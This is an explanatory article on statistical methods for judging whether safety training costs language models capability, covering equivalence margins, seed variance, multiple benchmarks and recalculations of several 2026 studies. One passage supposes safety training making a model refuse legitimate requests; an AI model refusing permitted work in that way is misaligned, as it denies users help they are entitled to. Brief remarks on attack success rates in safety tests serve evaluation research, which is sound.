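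The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 so that 5 percent falls outside each end, which matches the two tests. The true change cannot be beyond both ends at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still 5 percent.

In the 200-question example, the score changed by −4 points, with a paired standard error of 2.64. The 90 percent interval runs from −8.3 to +0.3, so the change is neither statistically significant nor equivalent to zero within 5 points. A change can also be both. Knopov and Shvai compared two fine-tuning settings on 25 BERT models and found a difference of 0.84 points on a sentiment test, with a 90 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.01. That difference is clearly statistically significant, and it is also equivalent to zero within 2 points. It is not equivalent to zero within 1 point, because the interval extends to 1.01.

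A company that only worries about losses could ignore the upper end of the interval and use what statisticians call a *non-inferiority test*. Yuan's plan used both ends and was stricter than a standard equivalence test. It required two separate 90 percent intervals to fit inside the margin. The *seed interval* treats each run's average change as one observation and uses a *t* multiplier. The *item interval* averages the eight runs on each item and then resamples the 160 items. At least seven of the eight runs also had to stay within 5 points individually.

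### Three tasks, three results

| | Extraction | JSON | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 97.50 | 98.75 | 93.75 |
| Average score after training | 96.95 | 95.23 | 63.59 |
| Score change | −0.55 | −3.52 | −30.16 |
| Seed interval (90%) | −2.07 to +0.98 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −35.65 to −24.66 |
| Item interval (90%) | −1.80 to +0.86 | −5.31 to −1.95 | −34.92 to −25.47 |
| Runs within 5 points | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
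| Verdict | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown | Not equivalent |

The six new seeds alone give the same verdicts, with changes of −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50.

The models passed the extraction test comfortably. Of 1,280 answers across the eight runs, they got 22 wrong that the baseline had right and 15 right that it had wrong. However, at least half of the extraction items involve a company and filing section that also appear in the sources of the preference data, so some of the preserved skill may be familiarity with that material.

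The loss on routing varied widely between seeds. It was 16.9 points with seed 1 and 45.0 with seed 5, and the SD across seeds was 8.2 points, almost twice that of the Greek reasoning model. If two teams had each trained once, one with each of these seeds, and calculated a 95 percent interval from the items, their intervals would not overlap. The baseline missed only 10 routing items, which limits how wide the intervals can be, so the first team's would reach no lower than −25 and the second team's no higher than −35. Both teams would have correctly reported that the recipe made routing much worse, but their estimates of how much worse would have been incompatible.

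Yuan suggests that routing suffered because most of the training pairs rewarded long analytical answers, while routing needs a bare label. This is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that three tasks are too few to test it. Yuan also describes the depth of the damage as consistent and only the later recovery as random. The evidence for this is thin, because the SD across seeds was already about 6.5 points at the checkpoint where average routing accuracy was lowest, and eight runs are too few to distinguish that from 8.2 points.

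### Why JSON passes one interval and fails the other

The JSON losses were concentrated on a few items. The eight runs lost 45 answers in total, spread over 17 of the 160 items, and five items accounted for 28 of those losses. Seven of the eight runs lost the same item. Most of the errors were wrong tickers in otherwise correct requests.

When every run does worse on the same items, the runs have similar average losses, so the seed interval is narrow. The item interval reflects how much the average loss could change with another set of 160 requests, which might contain two such items or ten.

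The average loss is therefore within 5 points for another run of this recipe on these 160 items, but it could be slightly above 5 across all requests of this kind. Both intervals exclude zero, so a loss very probably occurred, and "equivalence not shown" refers only to its size.

Neither interval covers both sources of uncertainty. The seed interval implies a standard error of 0.55 points, and the item interval implies about 1.02. Adding the two variances gives a rough combined standard error of √(0.55² + 1.02²), or 1.16 points, and a 90 percent interval from about −5.4 to −1.6.

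This counts the residual twice, because both intervals include it. The residual here is the chance variation in which run loses which item. Yuan's counts of lost answers are detailed enough to estimate that it contributes about 0.38 points of standard error. Counting it once reduces the standard error from 1.16 to 1.10 and raises the lower end of the interval only to −5.3.

More seeds would hardly have helped. By the same arithmetic, even unlimited seeds would leave the lower end at about −5.1, while doubling the number of items would bring it to about −4.9 if the average loss stayed the same. Extra seeds would be more useful for routing, which has a large seed variance.

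The third criterion was also close. The run with seed 4 lost exactly 5.00 points, and the plan did not specify whether a run on the boundary counts as within the margin. Yuan counted it as within the margin. Otherwise, JSON would have had six runs within the margin and failed this criterion too.

### A collapse that came from the scorer

During the pilot, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse halfway through training. The scorer required an exact match, and seed 0 scored 55.0 percent under that rule. Nearly all of the answers marked wrong were correct, but the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Under a revised rule that accepts both forms, the same checkpoint scored 98.1 percent. Yuan froze the revised rule before running the six new seeds.

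Extra seeds would not have exposed the mistake. The average over all eight runs at that stage is 61.6 percent under the strict rule and 98.8 percent under the revised one. At the end of training, 9 percent of extraction answers still used the altered form, so strict scoring could have reversed the one finding of equivalence.

The strict score is sometimes the right one. If a company's software accepts only "Item 1", the change would be a real loss for its users. Yuan kept strict scoring for routing, where the trained models sometimes invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", that belong to none of the five categories and that no sensible rule could mark as correct.

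*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a study of models stored at lower numerical precision to save memory, gives an even simpler example. Changing only the filter that finds the final answer in a model's text, with the text itself identical, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

### How many runs an equivalence claim needs

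Two runs per recipe almost never suffice to show equivalence, even when the recipes are equally good. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for planning the number of runs. For two separately trained recipes, an 80 percent chance of success requires about

runs per recipe ≥ 2 × *s*² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*²

where *s* is the SD between runs on the test and *m* is the margin. The value 1.645 comes from the 5 percent risk of error at each end. The value 1.282 comes from the 20 percent chance of failure, split equally between the two ends. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. With few runs, a correction based on the *t* distribution raises the number slightly.

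They applied the formula to the same two image-model training methods they had compared using Welch's interval. The score was the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar image above a familiar one. With an SD between runs of 0.0080 and a margin of 0.01, the formula, including the correction, gives 12 runs per method. The original study used two and failed to show equivalence. In simulations based on its variance, two runs per method showed equivalence about 3 percent of the time, so the failure is almost no evidence about whether the methods differ.

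The required number of runs per method grows quickly when the margin shrinks or the methods are not quite equal. A margin of 0.005 would take 45 runs. If the true difference were 0.0056, the value the study measured, a margin of 0.01 would take about 42.

When a capability cost is measured against a fixed baseline checkpoint, only the safety training needs repeated runs, so the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. The next table applies this version, with the *t* correction, to seed SDs from earlier experiments. It assumes that the true change is zero and that the claim is about a fixed set of items. The minimum is five runs because Knopov and Shvai do not trust the formula with fewer.

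| Seed SD | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 (Yuan, JSON) | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| 2.28 (Yuan, extraction) | 5 | 13 | 47 |
| 4.4 (Greek reasoning model) | 9 | 44 | 168 |

If safety training has a true cost of half the margin, a team needs roughly three times the number that the formula gives.

The weak point is *s*, which a team has to estimate from a few runs. For the image models, the uncertainty in *s* meant that the number of runs needed, estimated at 12, could have been anywhere from 4 to more than 400. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per recipe, and they tested pilots on the collection of 1,000 small image classifiers. When they used five pilot runs per recipe to plan experiments with an 80 percent chance of success, the actual chance was 60 to 66 percent, mostly because small pilots tend to underestimate the variance.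 Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the chance to 78 to 80 percent but required about 50 percent more runs.

Singh calculates the number of test questions separately, based on how often one model gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. Compressed models typically differed from their originals in this way on 14 percent of MMLU questions, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. They differed on only 4.8 percent of GPQA questions, although GPQA is the harder test, so the same margin requires 749. That is almost four times the 198 questions in the commonly used version of GPQA.

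These figures are too low for a two-sided claim. Singh uses 0.84 where Knopov and Shvai use 1.28. Using 0.84 would be right for ruling out only a loss, but for equivalence in both directions it gives a 60 percent chance of success instead of the stated 80. MMLU would need about 3,000 questions to reach 80 percent.

### Who should set the margin

Yuan describes the 5-point margin as a researcher's judgement, not based on any outside standard. It looks generous for JSON, where an increase of 3.5 points almost quadrupled the failure rate, from 1.25 percent of requests for the baseline to 4.77 percent for the trained models. A company that sends thousands of automatic requests a day might find that unacceptable, whereas a loss of 3.5 points might go unnoticed on a test where the baseline scores 60 percent.

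Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on non-inferiority trials requires each margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and states that no rule can cover every clinical situation. The agency's draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comments until May 2026.

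Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. By that definition, the people who would use the model are best placed to set it, because they know how much a wrong answer would harm them. A developer has an incentive to choose a wide margin. Developers can still propose one, but they should publish it before testing, with a reason based on how the model would be used rather than on what the test can detect.

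The choice of margin can determine whether a test finds equivalence. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five ways of assigning text to specialised parts of a small language model. With a margin of 0.03 on the paper's measure of prediction error, all ten pairs were equivalent. The largest measured difference was 0.023, so at least one pair would have failed with a margin of 0.02.

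A margin is hard to interpret when it is chosen after the results are known. *PRISM*, a paper on steering tool-calling models that shares its name with the agent-team study, tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the outcomes were known, and it labels that analysis exploratory. Singh made a related mistake in an audit of equivalence claims, at first using the largest drop each source had reported as that source's margin. Singh published a count of four claims that rested on too few items, then corrected it to one using the 2-point margin in the registered plan.

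Developers can make their conclusions depend less on any one margin by reporting the smallest margin at which equivalence holds. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports this figure as well as a margin of 5 points fixed in advance. One of its systems matched GPT-5.2 within 5 points but matched Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7. For Yuan's tasks, the wider of the two intervals gives smallest margins of about 2.1 points for extraction, 5.3 for JSON and 35.7 for routing. Readers could compare these margins with the loss they can tolerate, whether that is 3 points or 6.

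In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) criticise a fixed threshold of 2 percent as arbitrary and test for any loss at all instead of using a margin. They detected a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama model across 25,282 questions. Their standard error implies a 90 percent interval from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the drop is also within a 2-point margin. The significance test establishes that the model got worse, which is what an engineer looking for a software bug needs to know, but someone deciding whether to release the model also has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

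Margins can also be too lenient when they are applied to successive training stages. If each stage may score up to 2 points below the previous one, a model could lose almost 10 points over five stages and still pass every time. Comparing the final model with the original baseline prevents this.

### Many benchmarks at once

A developer with ten capability tests may want to claim that safety training caused no drop on any of them, while a critic may want to show a drop on at least one. The number of tests affects these two claims in opposite ways.

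If safety training has no effect and each of the ten tests has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the critic has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. If the developer falsely claims that there is no meaningful drop anywhere, at least one test has a drop as large as the margin, and that test would pass its own equivalence test at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring all ten tests to pass therefore keeps the risk of a false claim at or below 5 percent without any correction, but it makes a true claim hard to establish.

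| Tests | False "drop somewhere", no correction | True "no drop anywhere", 80% chance on each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 51% |
| 10 | 40% | 11% |
| 20 | 64% | 1% |

To have an 80 percent chance of passing all ten independent tests, a team needs about a 98 percent chance on each one. Reaching 98 percent takes about 1.8 times as many items or runs per test as reaching 80 percent.

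The usual way to limit false alarms is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one false difference appeared in 19 percent of simulations without the correction and 4 percent with it. The uncorrected rate would be 26 percent if the comparisons were independent, but false differences tend to occur together in pairs that share a model. In real results from six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant without the correction, and three remained significant with it.

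Yuan applied no correction for multiple comparisons because the planned headline claim required all three tasks to pass. When that claim failed, the paper reported a verdict for each task, which gave it three chances to declare equivalence wrongly. A Bonferroni correction would replace the 90 percent intervals with intervals of about 97 percent. The seed interval for extraction would widen to roughly −2.7 to +1.6, still well within the margin, so the finding of equivalence holds. *PRISM* reported 98 percent intervals for five equivalence claims for the same reason.

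Correcting each test separately can miss a small loss spread over many of them. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the evidence. The pooled test combines the items from all tests and checks whether the number that only the baseline got right exceeds the number that only the new model got right by more than chance would explain. It works best when many tests each lose a little. The max-drop test compares the clearest loss on any one test with the clearest loss that chance alone would produce among that many tests, which suits damage confined to one skill. Fisher's method, which combines the separate *p*-values, is a compromise between the two. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three results is significant, so the risk of a false alarm can reach 15 percent unless the team uses a stricter threshold.

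For example, the overall accuracy of one of their compressed models fell by only 0.11 points. The pooled test alone would not have flagged this model (*p* = 0.21), but the max-drop test gave a *p*-value of 0.014. That result could still be a false alarm, since the team examined many compressed models.

Averages can hide a loss in the same way. In Knopov and Shvai's image study, the newer method was ahead by an average of 0.006 across five test sets, within the margin of 0.01, but on individual sets it ranged from 0.028 ahead to 0.012 behind. Averaging Yuan's three tasks would give a loss of 11 points, which doesn't match the result on any of them. A team can test for equivalence on an average, but it should state in advance that the claim does not extend to each skill.

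These corrections all deal with random variation from the test items, so they cannot correct for an unlucky training seed that lowers scores on several benchmarks at once.

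## Audits: how often published comparisons understate uncertainty

Several groups have audited how AI researchers report uncertainty in articles about benchmarks, claims about compressed models, and tests of harmful behaviour. The audits show how common the habits that understate uncertainty are in this related work. None of them counted comparisons between a safety-trained model and its baseline, so the share of those comparisons that understate their uncertainty is unknown. Some papers that make such comparisons publish enough numbers for a reader to add the missing training variation and check whether the conclusion still holds.

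### Benchmarks and compressed models

The largest audit, by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, 16 percent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This criterion is lenient, because an article could meet it with error bars that cover only the choice of questions and leave out prompt wording and the judge. Capability-cost papers also have to account for variation between training seeds, because they usually train their own models, whereas benchmark articles mostly test existing ones.

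*EvalSafetyGap* also describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high *saturation*, meaning that the best models' scores were close together. Such a benchmark can miss a capability loss that harder questions would reveal. Error bars don't show this problem, because scores near 100 percent have small standard errors.

Singh's audit is more relevant to capability cost, because "compression did not hurt this model" is the same kind of claim as "safety training did not hurt this model". Singh searched method papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation for claims that a compressed model was as good, or nearly as good, as the original, and found 17, of which 16 were eligible.

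| What the 16 sources provide | Number |
|---|---|
| A margin stated in advance | 0 |
| Item-level results for the tasks in the claim | 0 |
| Item-level results for other tasks only | 3 |
| Only words such as "negligible", with no number attached | 10 |
| Too little for Singh's numerical check, or an unsuitable type of score | 5 |

Two of the claims Singh could not check come from some of the most cited papers in the field, which present their main evidence in charts without numbers.

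Test size was a smaller problem. Of the 11 claims that Singh could check, only one used fewer items than the formula requires for a margin of 2 points. That claim, from the paper that introduced the common compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 items when the formula requires 2,010. Even this result depends on how often the two models disagreed on an item, which Singh had to estimate from other models. The two-sided correction that Singh's MMLU figure needed raises every requirement by about 39 percent, so some of the ten claims that passed might fail.

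Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, all with published item-level results. Most were inconclusive. Among 1,398 comparisons of older models, 4.9 percent showed equivalence within 2 points, 26.5 percent showed a significant difference, and 69 percent showed neither. Among 309 comparisons of newer models from one vendor, 78 percent showed neither. These figures somewhat overstate how often a comparison of headline scores would be inconclusive, because some of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject with about 200 questions.

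In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different items right. A safety-trained model with an unchanged average score could likewise have lost some abilities and gained others, and readers would need the item-level results to tell.

Singh's most useful experiment for judging error bars tests how random choices during compression affect results. GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, both use a small random sample of text to decide how to compress a model's weights. Singh compressed four models five times with each method, changing only the sample, and tested them on MMLU and on school mathematics problems. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

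On MMLU, the standard deviation between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of items. An interval for one compressed model's score would therefore have to be about 2 to 6 times as wide as the item interval to cover both sources of uncertainty. On the mathematics test, which had only 1,000 items, the two sources were about equal, so the interval would have to be about 1.4 times as wide. These ratios come from compression and could be quite different for safety training. Still, the pattern agrees with the variance formula, in which an item interval leaves out a larger share of the uncertainty as the test gets longer.

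### Tests of harmful behaviour

A developer weighing a capability loss against a safety gain needs to know the uncertainty of both. Safety tests are often shorter than capability tests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that noise makes it hard to compare methods of attacking and defending language models. Common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent.

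Beyer and colleagues say that safety researchers rarely report uncertainty, but give no count. They name work at OpenAI by Guan and colleagues (2024) as one of the few exceptions, but calculate that some of its key results would be inconclusive if based only on the public datasets.

They also ran one well-known attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent depending on the chat format, the filtering of the attack text and the model's numerical precision, and it fell to 47 percent without a system prompt. An error bar that accounts only for the choice of prompts does not include this variation.

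In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight sets of safety tests by asking how much a perfect result would establish. If a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has a 5 percent chance of producing no harmful responses. AdvBench, a common test with 520 prompts, is more than long enough by this standard. If the rate is 0.1 percent, AdvBench would produce no harmful responses 59 percent of the time, and reducing that to 5 percent would take about 3,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common harms but too short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

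This audit examined test length, not how researchers report their results, but the same arithmetic applies to capability. If safety training made a model refuse one legitimate request in a thousand, most tests of a few hundred questions would show no refusals.

### Seven studies of capability cost

The next table covers seven studies from 2026 that trained models for safety, values or preferences and drew conclusions about capability from test scores. The studies illustrate different ways of reporting, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each way is.

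| Study | Compared with | Variation between training runs | Capability claim or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Starting checkpoint and another training method | None in the main tables | The method "effectively mitigates the safety tax" |
| Sun and colleagues (gradient projection) | Starting checkpoint and other training methods | None in the main tables | "Consistently improving the safety–utility trade-off" |
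| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Control trained on matching data | Not measured | "Preserving capabilities" |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Control from the same pipeline | Not measured | No "notable safety tax" |
| *DeShortcut-Align* | Starting checkpoint and another training method | None in the main table | A rise of 1.7 points for the larger model |
| Yu and colleagues | Another safety method | SD over three runs | Safety training does not weaken instruction following |
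| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | Starting checkpoint | Interval over eight runs | Equivalence on one task of three |

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is unusually clear about what its intervals leave out. The team trained models to adopt particular values by adding short reflections to the pretraining text. After pretraining and fine-tuning, they tested capability on seven standard benchmarks and gave intervals that account for the choice of test items. The appendix lists three sources of uncertainty that the intervals omit: judge errors, training seeds, and the noise from sampling new answers.

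In the abstract, the team claims without qualification that capabilities were preserved. In the discussion, however, they mention a small drop at the larger model size in the versions that received the reflections late in pretraining. They suggest that this could be random variation or a real trade-off between values and factual knowledge, but with only one run per version, they cannot tell which.

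Their choice of prompt format also matters. They put most generated-answer tests in a chat format but gave three multiple-choice tests as plain text, because the chat format could make the comparison between models unfair. Those three tests would miss a capability cost that appears only in chat.

The strongest wording comes from a different team, Sun and colleagues, who describe their method in *SAVeR²* as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". At each training step, the method removes the part of the safety update that conflicts with reasoning. A calculation shows that a sufficiently small step does not harm the reasoning objective. But real training takes many steps of finite size, and success on the training objective doesn't guarantee a good test score. The gradient-projection paper in the table uses a similar argument and warns that it is no guarantee for all capability tests. Showing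 that the tax is gone therefore requires measuring it and reporting an uncertainty interval.

Some related work does use paired tests. *SHARD* compares the helpfulness of answers to sensitive prompts before and after training. The significance test in its main table splits the data into three parts, which is crude, but an appendix adds a bootstrap over prompts and McNemar's test, which checks whether chance could explain one model winning on more items than the other. Nearly all the differences are significant at the 0.001 level.

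Those tests still don't account for the judge's errors. In a sample of about 50 comparisons, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters 75.5 percent of the time on helpfulness and 81.6 percent on harmfulness. The paper's claim that safety did not suffer depends on the same judge, which rated more than 90 percent of the pairs equally harmful. Two other judge models supported the main results, but they might make some of the same errors.

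### Two papers recalculated

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety examples written by another model damage the target model's reasoning because they differ too much from its own writing. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the target model rephrase the examples in its own words before it is trained on them. They tested DGR on several safety datasets, including DirectRefusal, which comes from work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on the safety tax in reasoning models.

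On DirectRefusal, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average over four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5, while DGR gave 48.7. On STAR-1, the averages were 40.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 44.1 with DGR.

The main tables include no repeated runs, but one of the paper's checks is a rough substitute. Xie and colleagues changed the start of a sentence in the rephrasing instructions from "This is" to "Below is" and trained again. The average fell from 48.7 to 46.5, and they concluded that the method is robust to the wording.

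Individual test scores changed much more than the average. Three fell, by up to 7.4 points, and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, rose by 6.2. MMLU-Pro has so many questions that this rise is more than ten times its standard error, so the choice of questions cannot explain it. Either two words in the instructions matter a great deal, or training is quite unpredictable. The 2.2-point gap between the averages corresponds to an SD of about 1.6 points between runs.

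The second paper is Sun and colleagues' *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Its method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), removes from each safety update the part that would change the model's performance on a small sample of general data. The starting version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.3 percent on the instruction-following test IFEval. The score fell to 57.3 percent with ordinary safety fine-tuning and to 63.0 percent with OGPSA.

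The next table recalculates four results from these papers. The item intervals treat the two models' answers as independent, because the published scores do not show how much the answers overlap. The last column adds an SD of 1.6 points for each trained model in the first paper. For the second paper it adds 1.8 points, the larger of the two seed SDs that Yu and colleagues found on IFEval.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval, items only | With seed variation |
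|---|---|---|---|
| DGR minus ordinary fine-tuning, DirectRefusal | +30.2 | 27.5 to 32.9 | 25.0 to 35.4 |
| DGR minus ordinary fine-tuning, STAR-1 | +3.4 | 0.5 to 6.3 | −1.9 to 8.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning minus starting model, IFEval | −7.0 | −12.8 to −1.2 | −13.8 to −0.2 |
| OGPSA minus ordinary fine-tuning, IFEval | +5.7 | −0.1 to 11.6 | −1.9 to 13.4 |

DGR's advantage on DirectRefusal remains clearly significant when seed variation is included, and would remain significant even with the Greek reasoning model's SD of 4.4 points. The advantage on STAR-1 is significant if only the items vary, but not once seed variation is included. It would remain significant only if the SD between runs were below about 0.6 points. An SD estimated from two runs is very imprecise, so DGR may still work on STAR-1, but one run of each method is too little evidence that it does.

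The capability cost on IFEval is also still distinguishable from noise, but only barely. OGPSA's advantage is within the noise. Comparing two training methods adds the seed variance of a second run, and papers that introduce a new method for reducing the safety tax depend on this kind of comparison.

### What wider intervals do not fix

Some of the MMLU-Pro scores in Xie and colleagues' table are so low that the scoring is in doubt. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing should get about 10 percent right. The model scored 7.6 percent after training on STAR-1 with DGR, and 4.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on another dataset, R1-ACT.

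A model with no relevant knowledge would still score about as well as random guessing, so scores below that level suggest that many responses contained no answer the scorer could use. The model may have reached the 5,000-token limit for reasoning and answer together before it gave an answer. With 12,032 questions, the item interval around 4.3 percent is less than half a point on each side, but someone would need to read the responses to tell whether the score reflects lost knowledge or unusable answers.

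The choice of tests can also decide the result. Sun and colleagues summarise each method by its "average gain" over ten safety and capability tests, and warn against relying on it alone. The published figures match the average of the relative changes on the ten tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain is 33.9 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 39.1 percent for OGPSA.

OGPSA's whole advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The starting model answered 3.33 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 0.79 percent, which counts as a 76 percent loss, while OGPSA raised it to 3.61 percent, which counts as an 8 percent gain. Without SimpleQA, ordinary fine-tuning would be ahead, with a gain of 46.2 percent against OGPSA's 42.5 percent. An interval calculated around the published average by resampling questions within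 each test would not reveal this, because every resample includes the same ten tests.

### When the published conclusion holds up

Large effects need little statistical care. Ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered the score by 39.3 points. With an SD of 4.4 points between runs, the 95 percent interval for that loss would still be about 30 to 48 points. Doubts about the scorer are a more serious objection to this result than the lack of runs with other seeds. A paper that reports a loss this large from one run lacks an error bar, but its main conclusion, that this training recipe lowers the scores, is almost certainly right.

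Repeating a comparison across models can also make up for missing seeds. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with the matching ordinary method in ten settings, using four models and up to three training procedures for each. They ran each setting only once, but the ten comparisons together show whether OGPSA's advantage recurs.

| Test | Comparisons in which OGPSA scored higher |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 10 of 10 |
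| IFEval (following instructions) | 10 of 10 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 6 of 10 |

If OGPSA made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all ten would favor the same side about once in 500 times. They are not fully independent, because they use the same questions and some of the models are closely related. But their agreement is still much better evidence than the single IFEval difference of 5.7 points, whose interval includes zero. OGPSA very probably protects factual recall and instruction following to some extent. The claim of consistent improvement does not hold for MMLU, where six out of ten is close to what chance would produce.

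An interval can also be too wide. Few papers give a paired interval, so readers tend to check whether the models' separate error bars overlap. By Wang's rule of thumb, this check requires a difference about twice as large as a paired comparison would. For OGPSA's advantage on IFEval, the same rule gives a paired item interval of about 1.6 to 9.9 points, compared with an unpaired interval of −0.1 to 11.6. Including seed variation widens the paired interval to about −0.7 to 12.2, which includes zero, so this result still depends on the seeds.

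Ignoring the pairing makes error bars too wide and ignoring the seeds makes them too narrow, so the two errors sometimes cancel. When the baseline is a fixed checkpoint, an unpaired item interval is about the right width if the seed SD equals the standard error of one model's score. For models scoring around 70 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, that standard error is 1.45 points, which is a plausible seed SD. With 12,000 questions it is 0.42 points, and most of the seed SDs measured so far are larger. Unpaired error bars from a short test may therefore be adequate by luck, while those from a very long test are probably too narrow.

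### The cost of doing better

Researchers often defend single runs by pointing to the cost of repeating them, and for pretraining experiments this is convincing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each. Using three seeds per version would have required ten more runs of that size.

In the same study, the fine-tuning data was about 145 million tokens, or 0.03 percent of the pretraining data, so the team could have repeated fine-tuning several times with very little extra compute. These repeats would have missed the variation from pretraining, but they would have shown whether the small drop in capability was larger than the variation from fine-tuning.

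Sun and colleagues report that one run on their hardware took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary fine-tuning and 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA. Five runs of each would have taken about a day and cut the seed variance in the IFEval comparison to a fifth. The paired interval would then have been roughly 1.1 to 10.4 points, which excludes zero. Testing the extra models would have taken more compute, and researchers with dozens of experiments cannot repeat all of them, but they could repeat the one or two comparisons on which their main claim depends.

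Safety tests can require a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one common attack needs 256,000 forward passes (the calculation that produces the model's next prediction) for every prompt. They accept that university groups often cannot run such attacks on a full dataset, and that a small, noisy experiment can still be a useful first test of an idea.

They also point out that if each paper uses its own small selection of prompts, later researchers have to rerun every earlier method to make a fair comparison, which creates more work for the field overall. They propose that each new benchmark come with a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. Capability tests rarely involve an attack, so a team with the resources to run the safety tests can usually run the capability tests too.

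The cheapest improvement is to publish the item-level results. Singh estimates that for a benchmark of a few thousand questions they fit in a file of a few megabytes. Anyone could then calculate a paired interval, group related questions, or check which abilities a model lost. This is one of five things that Singh asks of every claim that two models are equally good:

- a margin stated in advance
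- a paired equivalence test at that margin
- the share of items on which the models differ, alongside the difference in their scores
- the number of items used and the number required
- the item-level results

The list suits compressed models, but for safety training it lacks the number of training runs and how much their results vary. Readers cannot work out either from a single model's answers.

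Published answers would also help resolve contradictions between tables. Sun and colleagues' main table gives the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with OGPSA a score of 89.97 on HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but their table of model sizes lists what appears to be the same model at 87.07. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 88.34, so whether OGPSA beats it depends on the table. The team may have tested the model twice, or someone may have copied a number wrongly.

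Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on safety data with a low-memory method, and five of its eight scores, including three safety scores, are identical to those of the starting checkpoint. The training may have hardly changed the model, or the numbers may have come from the wrong row. If the model was almost unchanged, its 3.5-point gain over the starting checkpoint on GPQA and 2.6-point loss on MATH500 show how much scores can vary when a test is repeated.
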